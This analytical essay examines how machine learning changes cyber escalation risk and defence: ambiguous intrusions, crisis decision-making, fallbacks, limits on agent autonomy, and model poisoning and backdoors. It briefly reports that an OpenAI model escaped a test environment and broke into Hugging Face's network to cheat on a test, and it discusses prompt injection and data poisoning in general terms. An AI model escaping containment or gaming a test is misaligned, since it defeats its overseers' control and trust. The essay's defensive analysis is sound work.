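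Operational preparation, which means intruding into a network to make a later attack possible, can look the same as spying because much of the work is the same. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, said that Cyber Command's planners studied this in 2009 and 2010 and concluded that the first 90% of reconnaissance, defence and attack in cyberspace was the same work of finding a target and fixing its position. A victim who discovers an intrusion at this stage may have little evidence of what the intruder planned to do next.

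Hoffman argues that machine learning would further blur the line between spying and preparing an attack. If a spy steals a ministry's documents, the ministry's defences still work as before. If the spy copies the ministry's malware detector, the spy's government also gains what it needs to get past that detector. The ministry has to consider that possibility even if the spy only wanted to help build a better detector at home. Even sending the model a few test files could reveal something about it, so its owner may come to treat any contact as preparation for an attack.

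### Intensification in peacetime

Hoffman takes two routes to escalation from Healey and Jervis. In one, conditions gradually worsen in peacetime until they cause a crisis. Healey and Jervis distinguish negative feedback, in which reactions to an aggressive move reduce activity, from positive feedback, in which each move encourages a bolder one. The American strategy of persistent engagement, which calls for continuous operations against adversaries, depends on negative feedback. Healey and Jervis tentatively conclude that positive feedback is stronger.

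The US military's central cyber force did not exist in 1988, had about 25 members in 1998 and 900 in 2011, and had at least 6,200 in 2018. Iran's hackers concentrated on dissidents until Stuxnet, the US-Israeli malware, damaged the country's uranium enrichment plant. Iran then quickly built up its capabilities. In 2008, Chinese and possibly Russian hackers broke into both US presidential campaigns but only collected information. In 2016, Russia released stolen emails to influence the election.

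Staff numbers are weak evidence of danger, since the number of networks worth attacking or defending also grew enormously in those years. The comparison between 2008 and 2016 is more convincing, because the hacking was not technically new and the change was in what Russia was willing to do with the emails. Healey and Jervis concede that few of these incidents can be proven to be direct retaliation for another. They ask sceptics to accept only that competition might be intensifying or might intensify later.

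Machine learning could speed this up by making information about a rival more valuable and by rewarding whoever gets it first. Hoffman thinks states might then intrude in response to smaller threats. Some operations could also do far more damage than their planners intended. A backdoor in a widely used model might expose hospitals and banks along with the military target, and a criminal group might discover it. Messages between malware and its operators can lead to detection, so a state might give its malware more autonomy, which would make it harder to stop from spreading. According to Healey and Jervis, the effects of WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 attacks that spread around the world, surprised even the North Koreans and Russians behind them.

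### The record of restraint

States have hacked each other for decades without going to war over it. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness studied incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that responses were usually about as severe as the original intrusion. Borghard and Lonergan cite two cases of a state using military force in reply to hacking, an American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither target was a state. The two researchers offer four explanations for this restraint:

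- A state may not have a suitable cyber operation ready when it wants to retaliate.
- The effects of an operation are uncertain and often small.
- Using a tool can expose it, and the rival can then close the vulnerability behind it.
- Cyber operations seldom do enough harm to justify a military response.

Cyber operations can even replace force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people and approved a cyber operation against Iranian computers. Iran did not respond with violence. In the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano regard such operations as "offramps", or ways out of a crisis. They surveyed 3,000 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel about a territorial dispute between two imaginary nuclear powers, varying whether a cyber incident had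 triggered the crisis and whether respondents could choose a cyber response. They concluded that even populations with more aggressive attitudes tended not to choose a military response when they could harm the other side through cyberspace.

Other surveys have had more mixed results. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical attack that did the same damage. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, the reason is unclear, since people's psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism are similar. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans generally favoured retaliation in kind but would go further as economic damage and casualties rose. In survey experiments with US military cadets, Sukin and Hedgecock found that when attackers hid their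 role, escalation became more likely but less intense.

Ordinary citizens and cadets do not decide whether to go to war, although public opinion may influence those who do. Schneider's review of war games held between 2011 and 2016 is closer to the real decision because government officials took part. The officials used offensive cyber capabilities only after conventional strikes, and worried that using them would increase the risk of nuclear war. Most of this evidence concerns responses to an attack that has already happened, whereas Hoffman worries about a government that fears a future attack because it has just learned that a rival may know how to defeat its defences.

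Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have reduced tension so far, but point out that this happened during an unusually calm period between the great powers. They also interpret Kreps and Schneider's results differently, arguing that if Americans will not take a cyber attack very seriously, an opponent has more reason to try one. Erica Lonergan, who published the 2019 article under the name Borghard, maintains in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* that cyber operations can limit the risk of conflict as much as increase it. In March 2025, Healey and Singh's *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* still described the question as one of the most debated in the field.

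### Pressure in a crisis

The other route to escalation begins with a crisis over something else, such as territory. Healey and Jervis argue that cyber capabilities push states away from war in calmer times but could push them towards it in such a crisis, because of surprise, ambiguity and the fear of losing a weapon before using it.

Surprise matters because a cyber attack on an opponent's communications is most useful at the start of a war, and might directly kill few people or none. James Miller, formerly the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to open a conflict with a significant attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous". If leaders on both sides believe such an attack would work, it may not matter much whether it actually would.

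An intrusion whose purpose is unclear becomes more dangerous when war seems close. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, examined how a state might discover an intrusion during a crisis, mistake it for the start of an attack and launch one of its own. The intrusion might have taken place months earlier. They chose a crisis between the United States and China, perhaps over Taiwan or the South China Sea, because any such effect is likely to appear there. The danger is greater if the affected network supports nuclear forces. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a nuclear-armed state could mistake cyber espionage for an attack on its deterrent, and how malware could spread to nuclear systems by accident.

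A prepared cyber attack may stop working as soon as the target's owner installs an update. An attack designed to fool a particular model may also fail when engineers retrain that model. A state that expects war may therefore decide to use the attack while it still works. A defender that discovers a serious flaw in a model and has no quick remedy may likewise consider striking a rival before the rival can exploit the flaw.

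Borghard and Lonergan's work suggests that the time needed to prepare a cyberattack could help calm a crisis. Hackers need time to get into an important system, learn how it works and build a tool that works on it. WannaCry, for example, did almost all its damage to computers running one version of Windows. A government that wants to retaliate immediately may have no suitable tool ready, and the delay gives both sides time to talk. Hoffman concedes in a footnote that the time needed to attack an unfamiliar model could be stabilising in some circumstances.

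But when attacks take a long time to prepare, states that intrude years in advance also gain an advantage. They are ready when a crisis comes, and their rivals may not know whether they are. The difficulty of preparing an attack therefore makes sudden retaliation less likely, but does little to calm fears of an attack prepared earlier.

Much of the case for crisis instability rests on comparisons with past wars and crises. Healey and Jervis use Pearl Harbor, the mobilisation timetables of 1914 and the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American naval commanders followed standard procedure and used depth charges against Soviet submarines that carried nuclear weapons. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast on cyber and nuclear risks, one researcher warned that poor analogies such as Pearl Harbor and 9/11 can focus attention on worst cases or unlikely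 scenarios. The warning also applies to Hoffman, who deliberately chose a worst case, but it does not show that his scenario is impossible.

### A power grid in a territorial crisis

In a hypothetical crisis, warships from two rival states, Green and Purple, are facing each other near a disputed island. Green's power company uses a model to detect intruders on the network that controls the grid. A contractor trained the model two years ago. During a security check prompted by the crisis, Green's investigators find in the contractor's old records that Purple's hackers had access to the training servers for three weeks.

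If the contractor kept good records, the investigators can establish when the hackers entered, which machines they reached and whether they copied large amounts of data. They can compare the dates with the model's history to see whether it was still being trained. The hackers' tools and infrastructure may also make the investigators fairly confident that Purple was responsible.

Green cannot tell from this evidence why Purple was there. Purple might have wanted to copy the model for its own grid, to check whether its hackers were on Green's list of known threats, to learn how to evade the model, or to plant a backdoor. The lack of alarms since then proves little, because a successful deception would not trigger one. A clean test would not rule out a backdoor either. Even if Purple can get past the model, Green does not know whether Purple's leaders intend to do so.

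A short calculation, with invented figures, shows how the crisis changes what the discovery means. Let p be the probability that Purple was preparing an attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if Purple was preparing an attack ÷ chance of the evidence if Purple was only spying)

Three weeks of access is about equally likely in both cases, so the ratio is about 1 and the discovery leaves p almost unchanged. Green's leaders might put p at 10% in an ordinary year and at 40% with warships near the island, although the evidence from the servers is the same.

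Suppose a successful attack on the grid would do Green 100 units of harm, and striking Purple first would do 30 because of the fighting it might start. If p is the probability that Purple is preparing an attack, the expected harm from waiting is 100p. At 10% that is 10, so Green waits. At 40% it is 40, and striking first looks less harmful. A careful audit that finds no tampering would help only a little. If that result is 80% as likely when Purple was preparing an attack as when it was only spying, p falls from 40% to about 35%, still above the 30% threshold for striking first.

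Green's other options also have problems. It can retrain the model, but that takes time, and a new model trained on the same data may share the weaknesses Purple studied. It can turn the model off, but that removes a layer of defence when Green may need it most. It can break into Purple's networks to find out what Purple knows, but Purple might take that as preparation for an attack. If the two governments have a reliable hotline, Green could also ask Purple directly, though it would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

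If Purple planned to use its knowledge of the model, it may notice that Green is checking the servers and conclude that it will soon lose its advantage. If it was only spying, it may not realise how alarming an almost forgotten operation has become to Green.

Green has less reason to strike first if it can run the grid by hand. If manual control reduces the cost of a successful attack from 100 units to 20, and switching to it costs 5, the expected cost of waiting at a 40% chance of attack falls to 13. Striking first is then much the worse choice, even though Green still doesn't know why Purple was on the servers.

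### Volt Typhoon and the evidence so far

The best-documented case of ambiguous intrusions into critical infrastructure involves Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese state. In February 2024, security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly warned that the group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The US agencies judged with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to move from office networks to the equipment that controls physical processes, so that it could disrupt those processes in a major crisis or conflict. China has denied involvement.

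The agencies based their conclusion partly on the choice of targets, which did not fit ordinary espionage because a water company's office network holds few secrets worth years of effort. Breaking into the servers used to train a defensive model would not provide the same clue, because they would be valuable both to a spy who wanted to copy the model and to a saboteur who wanted to defeat it.

Volt Typhoon supports parts of Hoffman's argument and weakens others. It shows that a state may intrude years ahead of a possible conflict. A Lawfare article argues that Xi Jinping believes he needs to be able to credibly threaten US infrastructure, and that the main powers' reliance on cyber offence produces a spiral. Jensen and Valeriano note that the United States also revealed in June 2019 that it had placed malware in Russian power grids as a deterrent. However, Volt Typhoon relied heavily on stolen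 credentials and on administrative tools already present on its victims' computers, which let it avoid malware detectors without special knowledge of any model. The United States responded with public warnings and removed the group's malware from hundreds of routers, but did not use force. That fits the record of restraint, but it happened in peacetime and is weak evidence of how the same discovery would look during a fight over Taiwan.

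Evidence that states target each other's defensive models is much thinner. Hoffman's examples are mostly researchers' experiments and the Cylance case, in which security professionals broke the model. He also mentions a 2015 accusation that the Russian security company Kaspersky had uploaded fake malware samples to VirusTotal so that competitors' products would flag legitimate files, but that concerned commercial rivalry. He names no state that had broken into another's network to study or sabotage a defensive model. In The Cipher Brief's *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, a former CIA official writes that attacks on AI systems are already changing the threat, often faster than American defences can adapt. This claim is too general to confirm Hoffman's prediction. Governments have good reasons to keep such operations secret, whether they carry them out or discover them,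 so public cases would be a poor guide to how common they are.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a supposedly secure test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share machine learning models, to cheat on a test. No state ordered the intrusion, and Hugging Face detected it almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents. The incident gives some support to Hoffman's assumption that automated defence can work against sophisticated attackers. It also shows that an intruder can reach the kind of shared platform through which a backdoor might spread.

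### Two other futures

Hoffman considers two futures in which his picture of machine learning is wrong. In one, the security of models matures as cryptography did, and developers learn to build systems that resist deception without knowing the attacker's methods. In the other, research hits a dead end and models remain easy to defeat. The table compares the incentives he expects in each case.

| Future | Attackers' reason to intrude early | Defenders' reason to intrude |
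|---|---|---|
| Today's difficulties continue | Strong for well-guarded targets, because reliable deception requires box knowledge | Strong, because they need to know which deceptions to prepare for |
| Security matures | Stronger, because sabotage during development may be the only way past a good model | Weak, because the model works without advance knowledge of the attack |
| Research hits a dead end | No stronger than before, because attackers can defeat models already in use | Stronger, because fragile models need help against each new method |

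In both alternative futures, one side loses much of its new reason to intrude while the other side's reason grows. Hoffman therefore thinks the danger could persist even if the technology changed greatly. The evidence so far does not clearly favour either future, since the 2025 tests on language models suggest a dead end and monotonic malware classifiers suggest maturity.

Hoffman's conclusion about mature security also assumes that attackers can still reach the development process, and whether they can depends on how well governments and their suppliers protect it. If efforts to secure machine learning reach a dead end, a state's incentive to break into rivals' networks depends heavily on how far it trusts its own models. Hoffman expects that machine learning would then keep helping with cybersecurity much as it does now, without changing the contest between attackers and defenders. A state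 that uses its models in that limited way, with other defences behind them, has less reason to break into a rival's network every time it fears a new way of deceiving them.

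## Limiting reliance on models that cannot be fully repaired

Limiting reliance means accepting that a model will sometimes fail and arranging the defences around it so that the failure does little damage. The ministry can keep its malware detector as long as other tools and people catch most of what it misses and nothing essential stops when it goes wrong. According to Hoffman, the vendor CrowdStrike already has a dedicated team of experts who oversee its machine learning tools, but he questions whether such supervision can keep up as defenders hand more work to models.

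### Adding a second check

The ministry's detector uses static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis, or detonation, runs the file in an isolated environment called a sandbox and records the settings it changes, the files it deletes and the addresses it contacts. An attacker can append harmless strings to a malicious file, as Skylight's researchers did to fool Cylance, without changing what the file does.

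Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes an antivirus service that feeds both kinds of evidence to its models. When the Bad Rabbit ransomware spread through Ukraine and Russia in October 2017, Microsoft put the time to protection at 14 minutes. That protects customers who receive the file later, but not the first victim if the software lets the file run in the meantime. Holding every unfamiliar file for a quarter of an hour would solve that problem, but most offices would find the delay annoying. Some malware also checks whether it is in a sandbox and does nothing harmful there.

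A second check also changes the number of false alarms. Suppose the ministry's detector misses 1% of malware and the sandbox misses 10%, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. If their mistakes are independent and the ministry blocks any file that either check flags, only 0.1% of malware gets through. But on a day with a million files, 100 of them malicious, false alarms rise from 9,999 with the detector alone to almost 20,000. If the ministry blocks only the files that both checks flag, false alarms fall to about 100, but about 11% of malware gets through.

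### Why the second check has to be different

The 0.1% figure depends on the two checks making independent mistakes. With an independent sandbox behind the detector, an attacker's chance of getting through at least once in 500 independent attempts falls from about 99% to 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. The general formula is:

share that passes both = share the first misses × share of those files that the second also misses

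The sandbox's 10% miss rate is an average over all malware. Only its miss rate on malware that the detector has already missed matters here, and that could be anywhere from zero to 100%. At 100%, the sandbox would add no protection.

| Share of the detector's misses that the sandbox also misses | Malware that passes both | Chance that at least one of 500 attempts passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | About 5% |
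| 10% (independent mistakes) | 0.1% | About 39% |
| 30% | 0.3% | About 78% |
| 50% | 0.5% | About 92% |
| 100% | 1% | About 99% |

A check that misses more malware can therefore be the better purchase. Suppose one vendor offers the ministry another static classifier that misses only 2% of malware, but misses 80% of the files that fool the existing one. Another vendor offers a sandbox that misses 30% of malware, but its mistakes are unrelated to the existing detector's. A ministry that compared only the advertised detection rates would choose the classifier, which would leave the attacker with about a 98% chance of success over 500 attempts, compared with about 78% for the sandbox.

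Many products already combine several models in an ensemble, so that one may catch what another misses. Hoffman warns that differently trained models may still learn the same misleading patterns. Colbaugh and Glass, who described adaptive systems as "robust yet fragile", doubted that ensembles would be truly robust, because combining models does not remove the underlying problem. Buying from two vendors may not help much either, since many companies draw on the same malware collections.

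Checks that use different kinds of evidence are less likely to fail together. Project Blackfin, from the security company F-Secure, uses several models that each cover a different aspect of a network and jointly look for intruders. Hoffman thinks such a system may be harder to deceive than an ensemble whose models all examine the same data, but he reports no test results.

Even good security products miss some attacks. In 2025 a researcher at the security firm Outflank spent three months training a language model to write malware that could evade Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product for organisations. The malware evaded the product completely about 8% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025). If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts.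 The 8% figure does not measure how often a security team would have caught the malware later, when it tried to spread or send data out.

### Making the model itself harder to fool

Engineers can also reduce the number of attacks that reach the second check by using monotonic classifiers, which learn only signs of malice. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed them for malware detection and called the resulting loss of performance "the cost of security".

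Microsoft says its three monotonic models are good at stopping attacks like LockerGoga, a ransomware strain used against industrial companies in early 2019 that carried a valid digital certificate from a trusted authority. An ordinary classifier may treat a certificate as a sign that a file is safe, but a monotonic classifier ignores it. Microsoft said that one of the three blocked malware that no other model blocked, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is the company's own count and does not show what share of attacks the model caught, but it suggests that the model made different mistakes from the others. An attacker can still evade a monotonic classifier by removing suspicious features, although the malware may need them to work.

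Microsoft also runs many of its models on its own servers rather than on customers' computers. Attackers therefore cannot practise on a private copy and have to test their files where Microsoft can watch. This requires an internet connection to Microsoft. A military network without one has to run its models locally, and an attacker who steals a model can then practise on it unobserved.

Engineers can retrain a model on known deceptions, but this usually makes it less accurate on ordinary attacks. Hoffman adds that retraining on examples engineers invented can make the model more vulnerable to real attackers who use different tricks. The ministry therefore needs recent examples of its adversaries' methods. It also has to repeat its old tests after every retraining, because fixing one flaw can introduce another.

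### When everyone uses the same product

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment and some broadcasters went off air. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand.

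An ordinary programming error, not a machine learning flaw, caused the CrowdStrike crashes. The company's investigation found that the update referred to 21 inputs, while the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it accessed memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed.

Many essential services depended on this one product. The affected machines were fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. A backup server running the same software could crash along with the main one. A flaw in a widely used detection model could affect just as many organisations, and an attacker who exploited it quietly might go unnoticed for much longer than 78 minutes.

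A state can reduce this dependence by ensuring that its power companies do not all rely on the same vendor, and by keeping a few computers needed for recovery on a different product. This costs more and requires staff who know both systems. The second vendor may also see fewer attacks and so have a worse detector. Vendors can limit the damage from a bad update by sending each update to a small group of customers first, as CrowdStrike promised to do after the outage, but this delays protection against new malware for everyone else. Hoffman argues that defenders should err on the side of not creating the dependency where the consequences of failure are severe enough.

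### What a model may do alone

A wrong classification does limited harm until a person or program acts on it. According to Musser and Garriott, an effective response to an intrusion requires defenders to establish how far the attacker has got, cut off access, remove every foothold and then restore the systems. A program could attempt all of this automatically, even if it had been deceived. Hoffman gives the example of a defensive system that rearranges a network during an attack. An attacker who had poisoned the system might get it to connect an infected machine to healthy ones instead of isolating it.

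Defenders can limit what a model does according to how much harm a mistake would cause and how easily they could undo it. The table shows how a state might divide the work.

| Action | If the model is wrong | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an email attachment | One person waits for a file | The model acts alone |
| Disconnect a laptop | One person can't work for an hour | The model acts alone, up to a set number of laptops an hour |
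| Disable an administrator's account | The people who could repair the damage may lose access | An analyst approves |
| Disconnect the network that controls a pumping station | Operators may lose control of the water supply | A trained operator decides |

Ordinary software should enforce the limits on what an AI agent can do. A successful prompt injection may override a written instruction not to disconnect a pumping station, but it will fail if the agent's account has no permission to disconnect the station. Such limits will sometimes prevent the agent from acting when it should. For example, if the agent can act on only 20 laptops an hour, an attacker who learns this may infect 200 so that it cannot respond to them all in time.

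In 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes such as water treatment. The agencies advise operators to check first whether an established tool would do the job, and to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

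In May 2026 CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. They advised organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* reports. They also warned against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to TechInformed, and suggested starting with low-risk tasks.

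This advice is in some tension with the UK's Cyber Shield, since the NCSC helped to write both sets of guidance while planning agents that would defend critical networks in real time. The two are compatible if the agents are given wider powers gradually, as they prove reliable. The 2025 principles are voluntary, and their worked example, a model that predicts when a generator will fail, does not involve an adversary trying to deceive the model. An operator who wants to use a model against a foreign intelligence service has to plan for more than the example covers.

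### Human approval at machine speed

Requiring a person to approve every action could make defenders too slow. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* describes Auto-Exploit, a prototype by two Israeli researchers, Nahman Khayet and Efi Weiss, that uses language models to turn published information about software flaws into working attack tools. The prototype produced tools for 14 flaws, many of them in 15 to 30 minutes for about a dollar each. Skilled analysts had often needed weeks.

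Human defenders were already struggling with slower attacks. At Locked Shields 2019, an international exercise, 24 teams spent two days defending simulated national infrastructure while writing reports and answering legal and media questions. Participants rated their workload 3.9 out of 5 on average. The Swedish team used more than 20 chat channels to coordinate.

However, Auto-Exploit shows only that defenders have less time to install a patch once a flaw becomes public, and managers can deal with much of that by approving an emergency patching policy in advance. The prototype does not show that an attacker can get from a ministry's first infected laptop to its most sensitive server in 15 minutes. Fast detection also doesn't require automatic action. A company can use agents to find an intruder, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, and still leave the larger decisions to people.

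Human approval also requires staff. If the ministry's detector raises about 10,100 alarms a day and an analyst needs five minutes for each, checking them all takes about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour shifts. At the stricter false positive rate of 0.01%, two or three analysts can handle the roughly 200 daily alarms. Human approval is therefore realistic only if the model is accurate enough or the list of actions that need approval is short enough.

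A person who approves hundreds of correct recommendations in a row may stop checking them. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on automation can lose track of what is happening in the systems they run. An attacker could exploit this by getting one bad recommendation into a long list of good ones. Approval works better when the analyst sees evidence that does not come from the model, such as the raw login records, and can't simply click "yes".

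One compromise is to let the software act at once but only temporarily. It could disconnect a server for 15 minutes and alert an analyst, who decides whether to keep it offline longer. The ministry must also choose what happens if no analyst responds. An office laptop can safely stay disconnected until morning, but a hospital's patient records should probably come back online.

Another compromise is to have people decide on responses before an attack. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* describes proposals that combine automation with legal authority, oversight and responses fixed in advance. Managers can then consider, without time pressure, which actions would be justified and under what conditions. But an attacker who learns the rules may trigger them deliberately, for example by faking an intrusion on a payroll server the day before payday. These arrangements suit a defender's own network,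 where the defender has the authority to act and suffers most of the harm from a mistake, but they do not settle what software may do on other people's networks.

### A fallback that people have practised

A fallback is whatever takes over when the model fails or its owner no longer trusts it. For the ministry it might be a list of known malware and a rule that staff may run only approved programs. For a power company it might be older intrusion alarms and engineers who can run the grid by hand.

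CISA and its partner agencies recommend that operators decide beforehand how badly an AI system must perform before they return to conventional automation or manual control. Safety and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the system. Contracts should let the operator switch off AI features, and operators should ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the vendor. The agencies also prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the model without giving it permanent inbound access. With this design, an operator can disconnect a suspect model without interrupting the equipment, and an attacker who takes over the model has no direct route to the controls.

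Staff skills are harder to maintain. Engineers who have relied on a model for five years may no longer know how to run the equipment without it. CISA suggests training them to check its output against other evidence, including voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses. This training takes time away from other work, and a company under pressure to cut costs may question the expense of preparing for a failure that has not happened.

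A fallback may also give the attacker another target. Hoffman points out that attackers might aim at a defender's trust in a model rather than at the model itself, for example by making it produce many false alarms. If the ministry's rules turn the detector off automatically after 500 false alarms in a day, an attacker could disable it by triggering that many. A person should therefore investigate the cause before switching to the fallback, unless the model is doing serious harm. The ministry can also keep the detector running for information but stop it from blocking files.

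### What testing can tell a decision-maker

Officials who decide where to use a model need to know how it will behave when it fails. Hoffman proposes that they judge systems on auditability, resistance to poisoning and manipulation, and graceful failure, meaning that a model's failure does not catastrophically harm the functions that depend on it. Testing can provide useful evidence on all three, but much less on resistance to manipulation than on graceful failure.

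Auditability depends partly on keeping records. The owner can log each input and output with the time and model version, and give the AI system its own identity in the records so that investigators can separate its actions from those of staff. In Green's crisis, such records would show which decisions the model had made since Purple's hackers visited the contractor, but not whether any of them resulted from deception. Explaining why a model made a decision is much harder. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

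Resistance to manipulation is the hardest property to measure. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an updated taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. It sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life they affect and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and discusses the available remedies and their limits. Testers can use it to avoid overlooking whole classes of attack, but it does not provide a score above which a malware detector is safe.

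A model can remain vulnerable even if every attack in a test fails. If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 500 failed attempts, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%. To show that it is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those they tried, and a rival's best method may be quite different. Retraining the model weakens the evidence further. Hoffman therefore calls for research into guarantees that would remain valid as a model continues to learn.

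Graceful failure is easier to test because the tester does not need to know how an attacker would defeat the model. The ministry can switch the detector off for an afternoon and see what stops working. It should also test what happens when the detector keeps running but raises no alarms. Staff can stage a harmless intrusion, suppress the detector's alarms and measure how long it takes for anyone to notice. A delay of three weeks would show that the ministry depends on the detector more than it thought.

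CISA recommends beginning such tests on separate equipment, then moving to realistic copies of the system that include actual hardware, and only later to the live network. A copy will miss some important connections. Testing on the live network reveals them, but a mistake could cause the outage that the test was meant to prevent. Most operators will have to accept some risk of missing a connection and some risk of causing an outage.

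### Less reason to strike first

A working fallback also gives a government less reason to strike first in a crisis. If the government discovers a critical flaw in a defensive model, it can rely on the fallback instead of having to repair the model.

Green's dilemma over its power grid can be put in general terms. Let H be the harm of a successful attack, S the harm of striking first, c the cost of switching to a fallback and p the probability that Purple is preparing an attack. Waiting has an expected harm of c + pH, so striking first looks better only if:

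p > (S − c) / H

Without a fallback, H is 100, S is 30 and c is zero, so Green's threshold is 30%. Green's leaders put p at 40%, so they are tempted to strike. If a fallback raises c to 5 but reduces the harm of an attack, H, to 50, the threshold rises to 50% and waiting becomes the better choice. If the same fallback reduces H to 20, the threshold is 125%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so on these invented figures Green would not be justified in striking first even if it were certain that Purple planned to attack.

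An unrehearsed fallback helps much less. Suppose Green's engineers have never practised manual control and have only a 50% chance of making it work. The average harm of an attack is then 60 and the threshold is about 42%, barely above Green's estimate. A slightly more alarming report from the investigators would make striking the better option again.

A fallback also gives Green's leaders time to take the model out of service, examine it and retrain it without leaving the grid undefended. Purple gains less from exploiting the flaw before Green repairs it. Engineers who practise running the grid by hand also pose no threat to Purple, unlike hackers who enter its networks for defensive reasons.

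The formula leaves out anger, domestic politics and mistaken beliefs about what the other side will do, any of which might matter more than the estimated harm. It also gives little reassurance where no fallback can make failure tolerable. A government that fears losing control of its nuclear forces may see H as enormous whatever its engineers have practised, so even a small p could alarm it. For such systems, it may be safer to keep machine learning out of any essential role.

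The fallback must also be unaffected by whatever went wrong with the model. If Green's contractor built both the detection model and the software that engineers use for manual control, Purple might have gained a way into both during its three weeks on the contractor's servers.

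## Protecting models, data and suppliers from sabotage

In the power grid example, Purple reached Green's model through a contractor, without entering the network that controls the grid. Real attackers have good reasons to prefer that route, because a competent defender watches a deployed model for signs of interference, while many people handle a model during development. Hoffman therefore suggests that models may be easier to attack during development.

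Developers sometimes leave their systems open to attackers. In 2023 the security firm Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private software stores exposed on the internet, according to MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. About 70% let outsiders change the contents as well as read them. The stores held more than 1,000 different AI models, which an attacker could have copied or replaced without breaking in.

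### How one compromise spreads

A backdoor can pass from one model into others built on it, so a company that offers models for both commercial and military customers to adapt would be a tempting target, as Hoffman points out. In 2023 researchers at Mithril Security altered an open-source language model to give a false answer on one point, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, where anyone could have downloaded it.

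Shared datasets carry a similar risk. Some of the largest are lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the contents. If an owner lets an address lapse, whoever buys it controls what later developers download from it. Researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere showed that enough addresses in ten popular datasets were for sale to make poisoning practical.

Open-source projects can spread ordinary malware among the people who build models. For five days in December 2022, the pre-release Linux version of PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks, installed a malicious package with the same name as a genuine component. The malicious package exposed sensitive information on the machines. The attacker is unknown.

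The updates that let a vendor use what it learns from one customer to protect another can also spread a compromise. In federated learning, copies of a model on customers' networks send updates to a central model, which periodically updates the copies in return. Hoffman warns that an attacker who controls some of the copies could corrupt the central model and so expose customers whose networks the attacker has never accessed.

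### VirusTotal and the antivirus purchases

Two of the best-known suspected attempts to mislead defensive products involve VirusTotal.

In one case, McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of a particular ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples in a short time. The samples shared the same compile time, the moment when code is turned into a working program, and between 74% and 98% of their code matched. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool to produce mutated copies of one original file. Some of the copies would not run. According to an earlier version of MITRE's entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, several vendors still began to classify them as that ransomware, and the copies poisoned the data used to train vendors' models.

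The uploads seem well established, but their purpose is not. MITRE dates the case to 2020, lists the attacker as unknown and gives no supporting references. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats MITRE's description, so it is not independent confirmation. Hoffman says only that the uploads "may have been" an attempt at poisoning. None of the accounts reports a measured decline in any detector's performance.

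In the other case, Kaspersky was accused in 2015 of uploading fake samples to mislead its competitors, which it denied. A state could use the same method against a rival's defenders.

In May 2021 the threat intelligence company Recorded Future reported that Unit 61419 of China's People's Liberation Army was buying foreign antivirus software. Hoffman cites this as evidence that the army already buys such products, "likely" to find ways to defeat them. That purpose is the analysts' inference, and an army might also buy antivirus software to protect its own computers. Either way, a purchase sets off no intrusion alarm, and a vendor that sells through resellers may never learn who the customer was.

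### Compromises in 2025 and 2026

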